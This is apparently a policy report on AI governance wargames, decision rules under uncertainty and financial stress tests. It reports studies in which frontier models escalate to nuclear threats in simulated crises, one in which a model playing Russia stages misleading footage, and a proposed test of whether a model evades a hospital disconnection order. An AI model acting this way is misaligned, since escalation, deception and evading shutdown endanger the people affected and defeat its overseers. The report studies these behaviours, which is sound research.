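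The AI Futures Project used its own role-play while writing *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 runs, with more than 200 players according to a listing by SHRM, an American association for human resources staff. The project also offers on its *About Us* page to run the exercise for other groups. The public has seen the results mainly as part of the *AI 2027* story, so readers can't easily tell which events came from players and which from the writers.

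| Exercise | Design | Runs and players | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising, 2020–24 | Opposed teams play two governments and two companies | 43 games, usually with 8–12 players | Theft of AI models, broken agreements, no delays for safety |
| Two Moonshots | One group advises the US president | 6 runs | Split between outpacing China and reaching an understanding with it |
| Viral Uplift | One group responds to a pandemic | 10 runs, 119 players | Early warning comes first; dispute over restricting AI models |
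| Germany, Netherlands, France, 2026 | One group acts as a national cabinet | 3 sessions, 15–20 officials each | No threshold for a crisis; reliance on the developer |
| Canada, 2025 | Discussion of five scenarios | 1 day, about 30 people | Prepare for AGI within five years; cooperate with rivals |
| AI Futures Project | Role-play of an AI race | About 25 runs for *AI 2027*; over 200 players | Material for the scenario |

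### What recurs

In several exercises, the government had to take a company's word for what its AI could do. The European officials had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT, so they depended on the developer's account of the risk. The developer had a reason to play the risk down, and so did the government, which had funded the company and would have had to admit a mistake and damage a national asset by acting against it. In Two Moonshots, the American company had a reason to overstate its progress, because it would benefit if the players believed it had reached AGI. In Robot Insurgency, many players noted that most AI experts work for private companies.

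This result came partly from the organisers' story, in which nobody could check FlowGPT independently, so the officials were bound to notice the problem. But a ministry can check whether the same is true of its own country by asking how many people it employs who could test a frontier model, whether developers would give them access, and how long a test takes. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments use public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information. The outside tests in the minister's draft rule would also help, though less with a model that criminals had altered.

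Players also lost time because nobody had decided in advance what counted as a crisis. The European officials debated whether the attacks were a national emergency or an ordinary operational problem instead of responding. In Two Moonshots, recommendations depended on how each player defined AGI. A player who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted to bypass the government's usual procedures, while one with a weaker definition thought there was more time to act. The Viral Uplift players had to judge at what point another country's weapons programme would justify a response.

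This finding is easier to accept than the one about developers because it doesn't depend much on the details of the story. Anyone who responds to an emergency has to decide when it has begun, and officials can check whether their existing plans include a threshold for this. The exercises don't show where the threshold should be. If the minister set it at one hospital losing its computers, she would declare AI emergencies for many ordinary attacks, but if she waited for 50 hospitals, the declaration might come too late to help.

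The need for international help came up repeatedly, along with doubts that it would arrive in time. In Europe, negotiations moved too slowly for the crisis, and officials disagreed about whether to share information on the attacks widely or only with trusted allies. In Intelligence Rising, governments often began negotiating near the end, when one side was about to finish its AI, and usually failed to reach a satisfactory arrangement. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one team broke the agreement.

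The rules made cheating more likely to come up, since the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it would comply or defect. Real governments get no such prompt, but they do face the same temptation. The facilitators also told teams how hard cheating would be, given the effort that had gone into verification. The games therefore give some support for agreeing on inspections early, but they shouldn't be used to estimate how often countries would cheat.

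Cass-Beggs and da Mota advise middle-sized countries such as Britain that, if the leading AI powers won't cooperate yet, other governments can prepare agreements for those powers to join later. The minister could, for example, agree with a few allies now on whom to call about a rogue agent and what information to send. That would be useful even if the United States and China never joined.

### Where players disagreed

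The sharpest disagreement is over China. In Two Moonshots, players who worried mainly about falling behind wanted to hinder Chinese AI or speed up American AI, while those who worried mainly about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Both groups had the same intelligence reports, so the difference came from what they already believed about the danger. In Robot Insurgency, the choice between confronting China and asking for its help depended instead on who had launched the attack.

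An aggressive response could also make the situation worse. Two Moonshots players recognised that some ways of helping American AI might destabilise relations with China. In Intelligence Rising, a side that expected to lose the race sometimes attacked because it thought the winner would dominate it forever. The facilitators came to believe that an agreement to respect one another's independence, whoever finished first, would be critical. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if such an agreement protected Western countries. But this gives players who doubt that China would keep its promises no reason to change their minds.

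Recommendations about AI companies differ almost as much. Many players in Two Moonshots wanted to give companies capital and energy, while the Canadian report recommends stopping the development of AGI until it is acceptably safe. The Two Moonshots scenario opened with a rival's crash programme, and the Canadian scenarios included an uncontrollable superintelligence. People who want to promote AI and people who want to halt it can each cite an exercise with government participants, so officials' recommendations in an exercise should carry little weight in the debate over the draft rule.

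Some players of Viral Uplift saw AI as one more aid to people already trying to make biological weapons, while others thought it changed the problem completely. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. Those questions have answers outside the exercise. Laboratory studies can measure how much a model helps a novice, and police can say how many likely culprits they can watch. The exercise showed that the players' choices depended on these facts, but running it again wouldn't establish them.

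### Who played, who wrote and who paid

The players in Intelligence Rising were unrepresentative of future decision-makers. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be unusually concerned about AI risk. Other groups heard about the game by word of mouth. The players' backgrounds probably made their moves better informed, but they also mean that the people acting out a dangerous race often already expected one.

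The same problem affects the findings about China. Players usually portrayed the Chinese government as more consistent than the American one and at least as careful about safety. But none of the games took place in China, and most players came from Europe and the United States and were less comfortable in Chinese roles. So the result mainly shows how Westerners interested in AI imagine the Chinese government. It could still be correct, but it would have to be checked against Chinese policy and with people who know that policy well.

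The fact that no team ever delayed for safety is more interesting because many of the players knew about the dangers and had every reason to wait. But they were playing a race with victory conditions that would end that afternoon, and nobody would die if the dice went badly. Some may have just wanted to see what happened. A real chief executive would have more to lose both from a disaster and from letting a competitor go first, and the game can't show which would matter more.

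Some results follow almost directly from a game's rules. Intelligence Rising is designed so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments regulate them or prepare early, so it is no surprise that governments fell behind. The rules let government teams choose whether to act early, and most didn't. That is evidence about the players, although a team that can choose only two policy actions in a turn covering about two years has much less capacity than a government with hundreds of officials.

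The Canadian workshop's main message is even closer to its premise. Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose scenarios to illustrate neglected risks, and three of the five involved superintelligence. Their summary, which draws on both the discussion and published research, reasonably recommends taking such scenarios seriously, but the day was organised around doing that. Participants could comment on a draft, and the final report doesn't claim to represent all their views.

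Agreement between exercises would be stronger evidence if different people had designed them. The same few names recur in RAND's reports, the European sessions used RAND's format, and the Canadian report cites *AI 2027* among its examples of scenario work. If one designer assumes that governments can't evaluate AI models, players in six exercises may all report that gap because the assumption was built into the exercises.

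The organisations also have similar kinds of donors. RAND's funders for Robot Insurgency included Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in AI companies who has long supported work on catastrophic risk. The Long Term Future Fund, which supports similar work, initially paid for the study of Intelligence Rising. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings, and nothing in the reports suggests otherwise. But donors can still affect which exercises are run. A donor who worries about extinction is more likely to pay for an exercise about rogue agents than one about a country that loses its AI industry to needless regulation.

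The records of Intelligence Rising are also incomplete. Its three facilitators filled in their standard form for only 17 of the 43 games, or 40 percent, and wrote reports for clients after about a quarter. To prepare the study, they reread their records, separately listed what they remembered, and sorted the answers with a colleague who hadn't facilitated any games. Listing answers separately was a good precaution, but the facilitators had been exchanging stories for years, which may have shaped what each of them remembered. People also remember a game that ended in nuclear war better than one in which little happened. So when Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that something happened "often", they are relying partly on memory, and the word could cover very different frequencies.

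RAND's dedicated notetakers make its accounts of what players said more reliable, although its analysts still choose which remarks to report as findings. Recordings would let outsiders check those choices, but might make officials less frank. At a July 2026 exercise in which American lawmakers dealt with cyber attacks, organisers sent reporters out of the room so that participants would speak frankly, according to Defense One (2026). A reasonable compromise would be for two analysts to sort anonymous notes independently and publish how often they agreed.

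### What a run can establish

These weaknesses don't affect every finding equally. Suppose an official playing the health minister tries to disconnect a hospital, and a lawyer in the room points out that no law gives the minister that power. One run is enough to discover the gap, and officials can confirm it by reading the law, so it doesn't matter that the players were unrepresentative or that the organisers wanted a stronger law.

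A claim about what officials usually do needs much more evidence. If nine out of ten groups disconnected the hospitals too late, the minister would want to know whether the participants were experienced officials or students, and whether the briefing had encouraged them to wait.

Elizabeth Bartels, whose work on policy games Gruetzemacher and colleagues use, sorts games by purpose. Some explore how experts think a problem works, some change one condition to see how decisions change, some look for new options, and others judge players against a standard. The AI exercises so far have mostly been of the first kind, which is worth doing for a new problem. To find out whether independent testing leads to better decisions, organisers could give half of the groups a reliable test of FlowGPT and the other half only the developer's report.

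When organisers run a game only once or twice, analysts can learn more from the players' reasons than from their decisions, as Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*. A group might decide to disconnect hospitals because it trusted an intelligence report, because nobody mentioned the patients on ventilators, or because a former general spoke first. Each reason would suggest a different change to the emergency plan.

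### Whether role-play predicts decisions

There is some evidence that role-play can predict what people do in a conflict. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, tested it on real disputes whose outcomes they knew. In one, artists occupied a museum to demand government support, and in another, a country moved troops to its neighbour's border in a dispute over a dam. The researchers gave people short, disguised descriptions of the disputes and a list of possible decisions. Some people predicted the outcome directly. Others met and negotiated in the roles of the people involved, and the researchers treated each group's decision as its forecast.

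In *Role thinking* (2011), Green and Armstrong compared the methods across nine conflicts:

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Experts thinking through each side's role | 31% |
| Students thinking through each side's role | 33% |
| Groups of novices acting out the conflict | 60% |

Their earlier study, *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2007), found that experts who relied on their own judgement did little better than novices or chance. Green had also tested game theorists in 2002, and 37 percent of their forecasts across six conflicts were right. Role-play may do better because each person has to respond to what the others actually do, and those responses are hard to work through alone.

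The comparison covered only nine conflicts, and accuracy varied a lot among them, so a different selection could have changed the average. Green and Armstrong advocated role-play and did much of the research themselves. Choosing from a list of decisions that always includes the right one is also easier than predicting an open-ended crisis. And individual forecasts were compared with the outcomes of group negotiations, so some of the difference may come from the time and discussion involved in negotiating. Still, the gap between 33 and 60 percent is large, and most exercises have weaker evidence for their methods.

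Green and Armstrong's result doesn't transfer easily to the AI exercises. In RAND's format, the players all advise one government and discuss what China or an AI agent might do. That is closer to thinking about another side's role, which barely improved on guessing in their studies, than to acting out the conflict. Intelligence Rising has opposed teams, but its players decide the future of several countries over a decade, and dice settle some of the results. The people in Green and Armstrong's studies dealt with one dispute in which each side's interests were fairly clear.

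Even with 60 percent accuracy on each decision, players are unlikely to predict a whole series correctly. If a crisis depended on four decisions and players had an independent 60 percent chance of predicting each, they would get all four right about 13 percent of the time. The minister could use role-play to learn how a hospital trust might respond to a disconnection order, with real managers on one side and officials on the other. She should expect much less from a game meant to show how the whole AI race will end.

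### Millennium Challenge 2002

An exercise can also go wrong because the organisers can't accept what a player does. In the summer of 2002, the US Joint Forces Command spent about $250 million on Millennium Challenge, an exercise to try out new ideas about fast, information-rich warfare. It combined computer simulation with live troops and involved some 13,500 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing "Red" force, the military of a fictional Persian Gulf state.

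Van Riper knew the American "Blue" side would listen to his communications, so he used motorcycle couriers. When Blue's fleet came close and he expected an attack, he struck first with a large salvo of cruise missiles and a swarm of small boats. In the simulation he sank 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier. The organisers then put the ships back in play. Later they told Van Riper's Red side to turn on air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, and stopped it from firing at aircraft bringing in American troops. Van Riper gave up his command during the exercise and complained that the organisers had scripted the result.

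There was a good case for restoring the fleet. Thousands of troops were waiting to take part, and General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that ending the exercise on the first day would have wasted the rest of it. Defenders of the decision also said the simulation had placed the ships unrealistically close to shore. If so, the sinking was weaker evidence about real naval battles than Van Riper's admirers assume.

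The later restrictions are harder to defend. The command had promised an opponent who was free to win, but later acknowledged in its own report that controllers had constrained Red until the end was scripted. A Blue victory under those constraints couldn't support the new ideas about warfare. The organisers would have done better to record the first attack as a result, announce a restart, and treat the rest as training. They could also have rerun the opening with the ships farther from the coast to see whether the missiles still got through.

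An AI exercise could repeat the mistake on a smaller scale. If someone playing a criminal gets round the minister's draft rule in ten minutes by downloading a foreign open-weight model, the facilitator may want to forbid the move because the ministry has planned two more hours on safety tests. It would be fine to continue as if the move were impossible, as long as the after-action report begins with the rule's failure in ten minutes. RAND doesn't make this mistake with its prewritten second turns, because it doesn't present them as a test of the players' first response.

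### AI models as players

Human players are expensive and busy, so researchers have begun to replace some of them with AI models. In a 2026 study, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three frontier models play one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, the models had to reflect on the situation, forecast what the opponent would do, and choose an action. Panda and Reddie report that at least one side made nuclear signals in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). Use of tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind intended for battlefields, was just as common, and strategic nuclear threats occurred in 16 games (76 percent).

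Some commentators took this as proof that AI would make real wars more dangerous, and others saw an inexpensive way to explore strategy. Panda and Reddie reject both conclusions. They argue that war games exist to study people under pressure, whereas a game between language models gives information about the models. They suggest that the models escalate because their training text contains much more about threats and resolve than about backing down. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials discuss their doubts in private. Payne suggests that training models on human feedback may also encourage escalation. Panda and Reddie find this reasonable, but both explanations remain hypotheses.

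A war game from November 2025 produced almost the opposite behaviour. The National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT play Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers (Wolfe, *Playing the Adversary*, 2026). In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, and the game ran for five turns covering about a day. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, complained to the UN Security Council, banned Arctic crude exports and staged media footage to make Norway look like the aggressor. This split the NATO players between those who wanted to keep pressing Russia and those who feared losing the public argument.

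The model never made a nuclear threat, and Russia experts thought it too measured to be convincing. This was partly because the institute's instructions penalized escalation, based on the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home, and included no profile of Vladimir Putin's personal style. At one point the model proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment that seemed to serve no Russian goal. It also didn't explain why it chose one move over another, so the attachés had little information for working out the simulated Russia's aims.

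The model was good enough to create hard choices for people, which is useful in training. Wolfe also suggests using such models to find where allies' interests differ. But this was a single game with an off-the-shelf model, and no human team played Russia in the same scenario for comparison. This game and Payne's results suggest that a model's aggressiveness depends heavily on its training and on how researchers set up the game. A planner could make the simulated Russia restrained or reckless by changing the instructions, and would learn little about the real Russia from either version.

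Using models to support the game carries less risk. Panda and Reddie recommend using them to draft background papers, prepare answers to questions players may ask, and look for contradictions in a scenario before anyone plays it. During the game, a model could help the human playing a criminal think of moves, or help an umpire judge an unusual one. Afterwards, it could search hundreds of pages of notes for places where a player's stated reason didn't match the decision. A person should check those passages against the original notes, because a model can misread a sarcastic remark and report it as a finding.

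When the role is a rogue AI agent, it is an advantage that AI players tell us only about AI, although this is an objection to using them in other roles. Human players have to guess what such an agent would do, whereas a model's behaviour is at least an AI's. For the hospital exercise, officials could put a model in a sealed copy of a hospital network, give it a goal, and see whether it looks for ways around a disconnection order. They would learn only about that model with those instructions, and a newer model, or the same one outside a test, might behave differently.

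## Comparing measures when nobody agrees on the odds

After the exercises, the minister has a list of gaps to fix and some alternatives to her draft rule. She still has to choose among them, and her advisers put the chance of a dangerous future anywhere from 1 to 30 percent. She can compare measures in several ways without first resolving that disagreement. These methods can lead to different choices from the same figures, so she needs to know what each one leaves out.

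### Three measures in three futures

In this invented table, AI progress is slow, steady or dangerous, and the ministry can adopt one of three measures. The figures are net benefits to Britain in billions of pounds, so they include both what people gain from AI and the harm it does.

| Measure | Slow progress | Steady progress | Dangerous progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 100 | 80 | −200 |
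| Strict licensing now | 20 | 10 | −20 |
| Monitoring, with rules held ready | 90 | 65 | −70 |

Under strict licensing, no company may release a capable model without a permit. This prevents most of the damage in the dangerous future and most of the benefit in the other two. Monitoring lets companies release models while officials watch for warning signs and keep restrictions ready. It does worse than licensing in the dangerous future because the restrictions start after some of the harm has happened.

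A minister who follows maximin looks only at each measure's worst result. These are −200, −20 and −70, so she chooses licensing. Compared with monitoring, licensing saves £50 billion in the dangerous future but gives up £70 billion in the slow one and £55 billion in the steady one. Maximin leaves those losses out, so she would still choose licensing if monitoring were worth £9 trillion in the slow future. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of economists' models for comparing climate policies, finds that maximin decisions are often too conservative.

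Minimax regret makes use of the other columns too. Licensing achieves 20 in the slow future, where the best measure achieves 100, so its regret there is 80. The minister works out the other regrets in the same way and picks the measure whose largest regret is smallest:

| Measure | Regret if slow | Regret if steady | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 | 0 | 180 | 180 |
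| Strict licensing now | 80 | 70 | 0 | 80 |
| Monitoring, with rules held ready | 10 | 15 | 50 | 50 |

This time she chooses monitoring. The method suits a politician who expects a public inquiry, because nobody could later show that another measure on the list would have been better by more than £50 billion.

### Bringing the odds back in

The table also shows how precisely the minister would need to know the odds. Suppose the two safer futures are equally likely and the dangerous one has probability p. Having no new rules is worth 90 on average in the safer futures and −200 in the dangerous one, so its expected value is 90(1 − p) − 200p, or 90 − 290p. The same calculation gives 77.5 − 147.5p for monitoring and 15 − 35p for licensing.

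Adding no new rules has the highest expected value if p is below about 9 percent (12.5/142.5). Monitoring is best from there to about 56 percent (62.5/112.5), and licensing is best above that. So the adviser who says 1 percent should oppose new rules, and the one who says 30 percent should support monitoring. Neither estimate is high enough to favor licensing, the maximin choice.

Compromising on monitoring would cost the sceptic fairly little. By his odds, monitoring is worth about £11 billion less than having no new rules, while by the worried adviser's odds it is worth about £30 billion more. If neither can convince the other, this difference is an argument for monitoring, provided they both accept the figures in the table.

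Some of those figures matter far more than others. The lower break-even point stays between about 7 and 10 percent whether the slow future is much more likely than the steady one or much less likely. But if the dangerous future without rules would cost £2 trillion instead of £200 billion, the break-even point drops to about 0.6 percent, and even the sceptic should want monitoring.

### How a rejected measure can change the choice

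Now someone in the ministry proposes a fourth measure, halting frontier AI and spending heavily on defences against foreign models. In the same invented units, it is worth −50 in the slow and steady futures and 30 in the dangerous one. This raises the best result in the dangerous future from −20 to 30, which adds 50 to the regret of each original measure there.

| Measure | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
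|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 180 | 230 |
| Strict licensing now | 80 | 80 |
| Monitoring, with rules held ready | 50 | 100 |
| Halt | not on the list | 150 |

Licensing's largest regret doesn't change, because it was in the slow future. It is now the smallest figure in the column, so the minister switches from monitoring to licensing because of a halt that she doesn't choose. An official who wanted licensing all along could get it by proposing a halt that nobody supports. Maximin and expected value don't have this flaw, because their ranking of two measures doesn't depend on what else is on the list.

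Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, compare the problem to a spoiler candidate in an election. In their example, 60 percent of voters prefer a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40 percent prefer a tax alone. If a second version of the mix joins the ballot and the 60 percent split evenly between the two, the tax wins with its 40 percent. A supporter of regret could reply that considering the halt showed that monitoring falls further short in the dangerous future than anyone had realised. That is fair if the halt is a serious option, but officials decide which options are serious and can steer the result that way.

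Mogensen and Thorstad suggest judging measures against a fixed threshold instead. This is a form of satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough. The minister might require a measure to be worth at least £50 billion in both safer futures and to lose no more than £100 billion in the dangerous one. Only monitoring passes, whether or not the halt is among the options. If she lowered the maximum loss to £50 billion, no measure would pass, and she would have to improve one or lower her standards.

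### Robust Decision Making

Real futures differ in many more ways than the three in the table, and a measure may fail only under a combination of conditions that nobody thought to write up as a scenario. Robust Decision Making, which Lempert and others at RAND developed around 2000, uses computers to find such combinations.

The analysts start by listing the goals, the possible measures, the uncertainties, and one or more models that calculate what each measure would achieve under given conditions. For the AI rule, one goal might be fewer days without hospital computers, and one uncertainty might be how long developers take to notice that criminals are misusing a model. A computer then generates hundreds or thousands of combinations of values for the uncertainties and tests every measure under each one.

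Next the analysts look for conditions that the failures have in common. An algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method does this by trimming ranges of values a little at a time until most of the remaining runs are failures. In a hypothetical case, it might show that monitoring mostly fails when officials need more than six months to detect a danger and AI capabilities double in less than four. The ministry could then require developers to report incidents sooner, and the analysts would run the revised measure through the same futures. Those futures are only a sample, so the analysts also search for new ones in which the revised measure fails.

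Officials can use probabilities at the end, when they ask whether the conditions for failure are likely enough to justify acting to avoid them. Lempert and his colleagues aim to reduce a complicated problem to a few trade-offs that decision-makers can think about, but they don't promise to find the best strategy.

Robalino and Lempert applied the method to climate policy in a 2000 study that Mogensen and Thorstad describe. They compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two. Their model simulated many energy users whose choices affected the economy and later policy, which then affected the users' next choices. Some inputs were well known, such as the 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air before industrialisation, but others were uncertain. The effect of energy costs on economic growth, for example, could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.1.

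There were far too many possible combinations to run, so a search algorithm selected 1,611 to represent them. Robalino and Lempert then identified the five uncertainties that mattered most to the decision and calculated each policy's regret as those five varied. The combined policy could beat the tax alone if energy users had different preferences and either the new technologies became cheaper with scale or people learned about them by adopting them. It was preferable when heavy climate damage and this kind of departure from textbook economics were both at least moderately likely. This result is useful because people who disagree about the exact odds can often agree on "moderately likely". Lempert (2025) still uses the case to demonstrate the method in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

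That study depended on one model, and rival climate models can support different policies. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) therefore combines two of the methods from the minister's table. It uses expected value for the uncertain numbers inside each model, then picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the models. Accounting for the chance that a model is wrong in this way favours faster emissions cuts.

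### The missing model of AI

AI governance seems to have no comparable study. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a project proposal posted on the forum LessWrong, calls for one, and its author had not seen anyone use computers to explore large numbers of futures in this field. Writing scenarios by hand may not be enough, because each open question multiplies the number of futures. In the proposal's example, a conflict over Taiwan could begin with a blockade or an invasion, the island's chip factories could survive or not, and the United States could have stockpiled chips or not.

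Lempert has worked on AI, but with a different method. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) reports on a one-day workshop in June 2024. The 12 participants, including business leaders and two former members of Congress, read about two favourable futures set in 2045 and worked backwards to how society might have reached them. They also discussed historical cases, such as late nineteenth-century monopolies. Such a workshop can help people agree on goals and think of measures, but nobody ran the measures through a model.

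Economists have mathematical models of AI races, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites several. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams deciding how much safety to give up for speed, and found that the danger can grow when teams know more about one another's progress. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones weighed faster economic growth against a risk of extinction, and found that the risk worth accepting depended heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. Models like these help people reason about incentives, but the minister can't use them to work out how many hospital attacks she would prevent by detecting misuse three months earlier.

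A model of the draft rule would have to connect safety tests to the AI models that companies release, those releases to attacks, and the attacks to damage. It would also have to include how developers and foreign governments respond. Nobody has good measurements for most of these links. Analysts could try a wide range of values for each, as the method intends, but if the ranges are wide enough, every measure succeeds in some futures and fails in others. Running the model more times also won't reveal a response that the programmers left out, such as a developer moving abroad.

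A small model would be more credible than one of the whole AI race. Officials could, for example, simulate an attack spreading through hospital networks, because they can count the machines, look up how the networks connect, and time how long staff take to disconnect them. The LessWrong proposal acknowledges that if several think tanks adopted the same model, they could all miss the same danger, and it warns that AI companies could use a public model to predict what safety groups will do.

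### A pass mark for banks

Bank regulators have the data and models that AI analysts lack, and use them to run stress tests with a pass mark. They write one severe scenario and check whether each bank would have enough capital left at the worst point of the scenario. Capital is roughly the shareholders' own money, which absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything. Regulators measure it as a share of the bank's assets, after giving riskier assets more weight.

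In the American version, officials feed the scenario and the banks' data into the central bank's own models, according to the Federal Reserve's *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Background* (2026). The 2026 scenario was a severe global recession in which unemployment rose to 10 percent and prices fell by 30 percent for houses, 39 percent for commercial property and 58 percent for shares. The Federal Reserve's *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Introduction* (2026) reports that the 32 banks tested would together lose nearly $708 billion. Their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent, and every bank would stay above the required minimum of 4.5 percent.

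Nobody had to agree on the chance of such a recession to run the test, but the result depends on the scenario officials write. Interest rates fell by less in the 2026 scenario than in the 2025 one, which raised the banks' projected interest income. The increase more than offset larger projected losses elsewhere, so the capital ratio fell by less than in recent years. The 2026 scenario also had a smaller fall in output (4.6 percent, compared with 7.8 percent in the 2025 scenario) but a larger fall in share prices. The Federal Reserve (2026) judged the two scenarios similar in severity.

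A bank can also fail in a way that the scenario doesn't cover. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. It wasn't yet due for a supervisory stress test, but a test might not have helped, because the Federal Reserve's 2022 scenario assumed very low interest rates.

The American results normally help set how much capital each bank must hold. The Federal Reserve kept its existing capital requirements until 2027 while it considers public comments on its models, so the 2026 results did not affect those requirements. Publishing the models lets outsiders find mistakes, but it can also help banks arrange their business to do well on the test. An AI regulator that published its safety tests would face the same trade-off.

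### Calls to stress test finance for AI

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests of the British financial system. Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the committee wanted the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, to help firms prepare for market shocks set off by automated systems. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that neither regulator was running AI-specific tests of markets or cyber defences. The committee accused them of waiting to see what happened.

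The Bank rejected the accusation in April. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), its deputy governor for financial stability, agreed that stress tests were valuable and described work already under way. The Bank was analysing scenarios for AI investment and adoption to feed into its broader stress tests, and was adding AI scenarios to its tests of cyber defences and operations. An industry group it co-chairs had also published two severe cyber scenarios for firms to use.

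The Bank was also working with foreign authorities to simulate herding, in which many AI trading agents do the same thing at once. If hundreds of firms used agents built on similar models, a fall in prices could lead all the agents to sell, which would push prices down further. Breeden said the simulations might also show how to give agents goals that make this less likely. She said financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly.

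Breeden didn't promise a separate AI test with a pass mark, and there was good reason to wait, because the Bank would first need to estimate how much each firm would lose when the agents sold. The herding simulations were meant to provide some of that knowledge. Bruce (2026) reports in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed the Bank's work "to some extent" but criticised the Treasury. The Treasury had not yet used its power to bring the main AI and cloud companies under the regime for critical suppliers to finance. This matters for stress testing too, because if ten banks rely on the same AI company, testing each bank separately can miss that one failure would hit them all.

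Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, would apply bank-style requirements to AI developers. Developers would have to spend more on testing and independent audits as the danger from their internal systems grew. One proposed metric multiplies the computing power used to train a model by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model acts and one for how many systems and users it can affect. With invented figures, a model with 100 units of computing power and scores of 0.5 and 0.2 would rate 10. If the company connected it to more systems and the second score rose to 0.8, the rating would rise to 40.

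Developers would have a reason to report low scores, as banks have had when using their own models to assess risk. International rules now prevent a bank's model from reducing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of the figure under the standard method. Mehta proposes that developers likewise publish scores calculated by a standard method beside their own. Mehta concedes that the comparison with banking fails in several ways. An auditor can't check AI capability against a balance sheet, no market continually reprices a developer's risk, and no central bank can rescue the system with money after an AI has spread. Ratios built on rough guesses could therefore give false assurance. Until someone has tested the measures on real systems, the minister would be wise to use them to decide what to investigate rather than what to approve.

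### When a worst-case rule makes sense

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw the review of federal regulations under President Obama, calls maximin a terrible idea for regulation in general. In *Maximin* (2020) he makes exceptions for four situations. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may give the same answer, because the worst case is either very bad and fairly likely, or unlikely but so bad that its expected cost is still large. Maximin adds something in the other two, when the most extreme outcomes are more likely than usual statistical models assume, or when regulators can't assign probabilities at all. Even then, Sunstein would be cautious if avoiding the worst case meant very high costs or losing very large gains.

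The philosopher John Rawls set similar conditions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), arguing that maximin is reasonable when people don't know the odds, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and could not accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. The choice in the minister's table meets the first condition but not the second, since licensing gives up £55 billion or more in the safer futures compared with monitoring. If the dangerous future meant human extinction, the third condition would hold and those gains would look small beside the loss.

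Some economists argue that nobody can do without probabilities, because people who choose between gambles act as if they had some. On that view, a minister who picks licensing over monitoring is acting as if the probability of danger were above 56 percent, even if she says she doesn't know it. Philosophers such as James Joyce reply that incomplete evidence calls for equally incomplete opinions. The calculation is still a useful check, because a minister who finds 56 percent absurd should at least ask what else justifies licensing.

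In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman reached a worst-case conclusion while still using probabilities. His argument concerns fat tails, in which the probability of a loss falls slowly as the loss grows. Suppose a £1 billion disaster has a one-in-ten chance of happening, for an expected loss of £100 million. If each doubling of the cost halves the probability, a £2 billion disaster and a £4 billion disaster each add another £100 million to the expected loss, and the total grows without limit as larger disasters are included. If each doubling cuts the probability to a quarter, the additions shrink to £50 million, then £25 million, and the total never exceeds £200 million.

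Catastrophes are rare, so analysts have little data on how quickly their probability falls as their severity rises. Weitzman showed that this ignorance can produce a fat tail in a reasonable estimate. Each further loss also hurts more as a society becomes poorer. Under his assumptions, people would give up an almost unlimited amount to protect themselves against the worst climate outcomes. He didn't recommend doing so, but concluded that the result of a cost-benefit analysis can depend mostly on where the analyst caps the worst possible loss. The same is true of the minister's table, where raising one loss from £200 billion to £2 trillion changed the sceptic's choice.

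William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that Weitzman's result holds only under particular assumptions about the tail and about how people value extreme losses. He pointed out that societies don't spend unlimited sums on other unlikely catastrophes, such as asteroid strikes. Weitzman had listed runaway computer systems among several possible global catastrophes. Even if each of these justified almost unlimited spending, a government would have to divide a limited budget among them, which would require some view of their relative likelihood.

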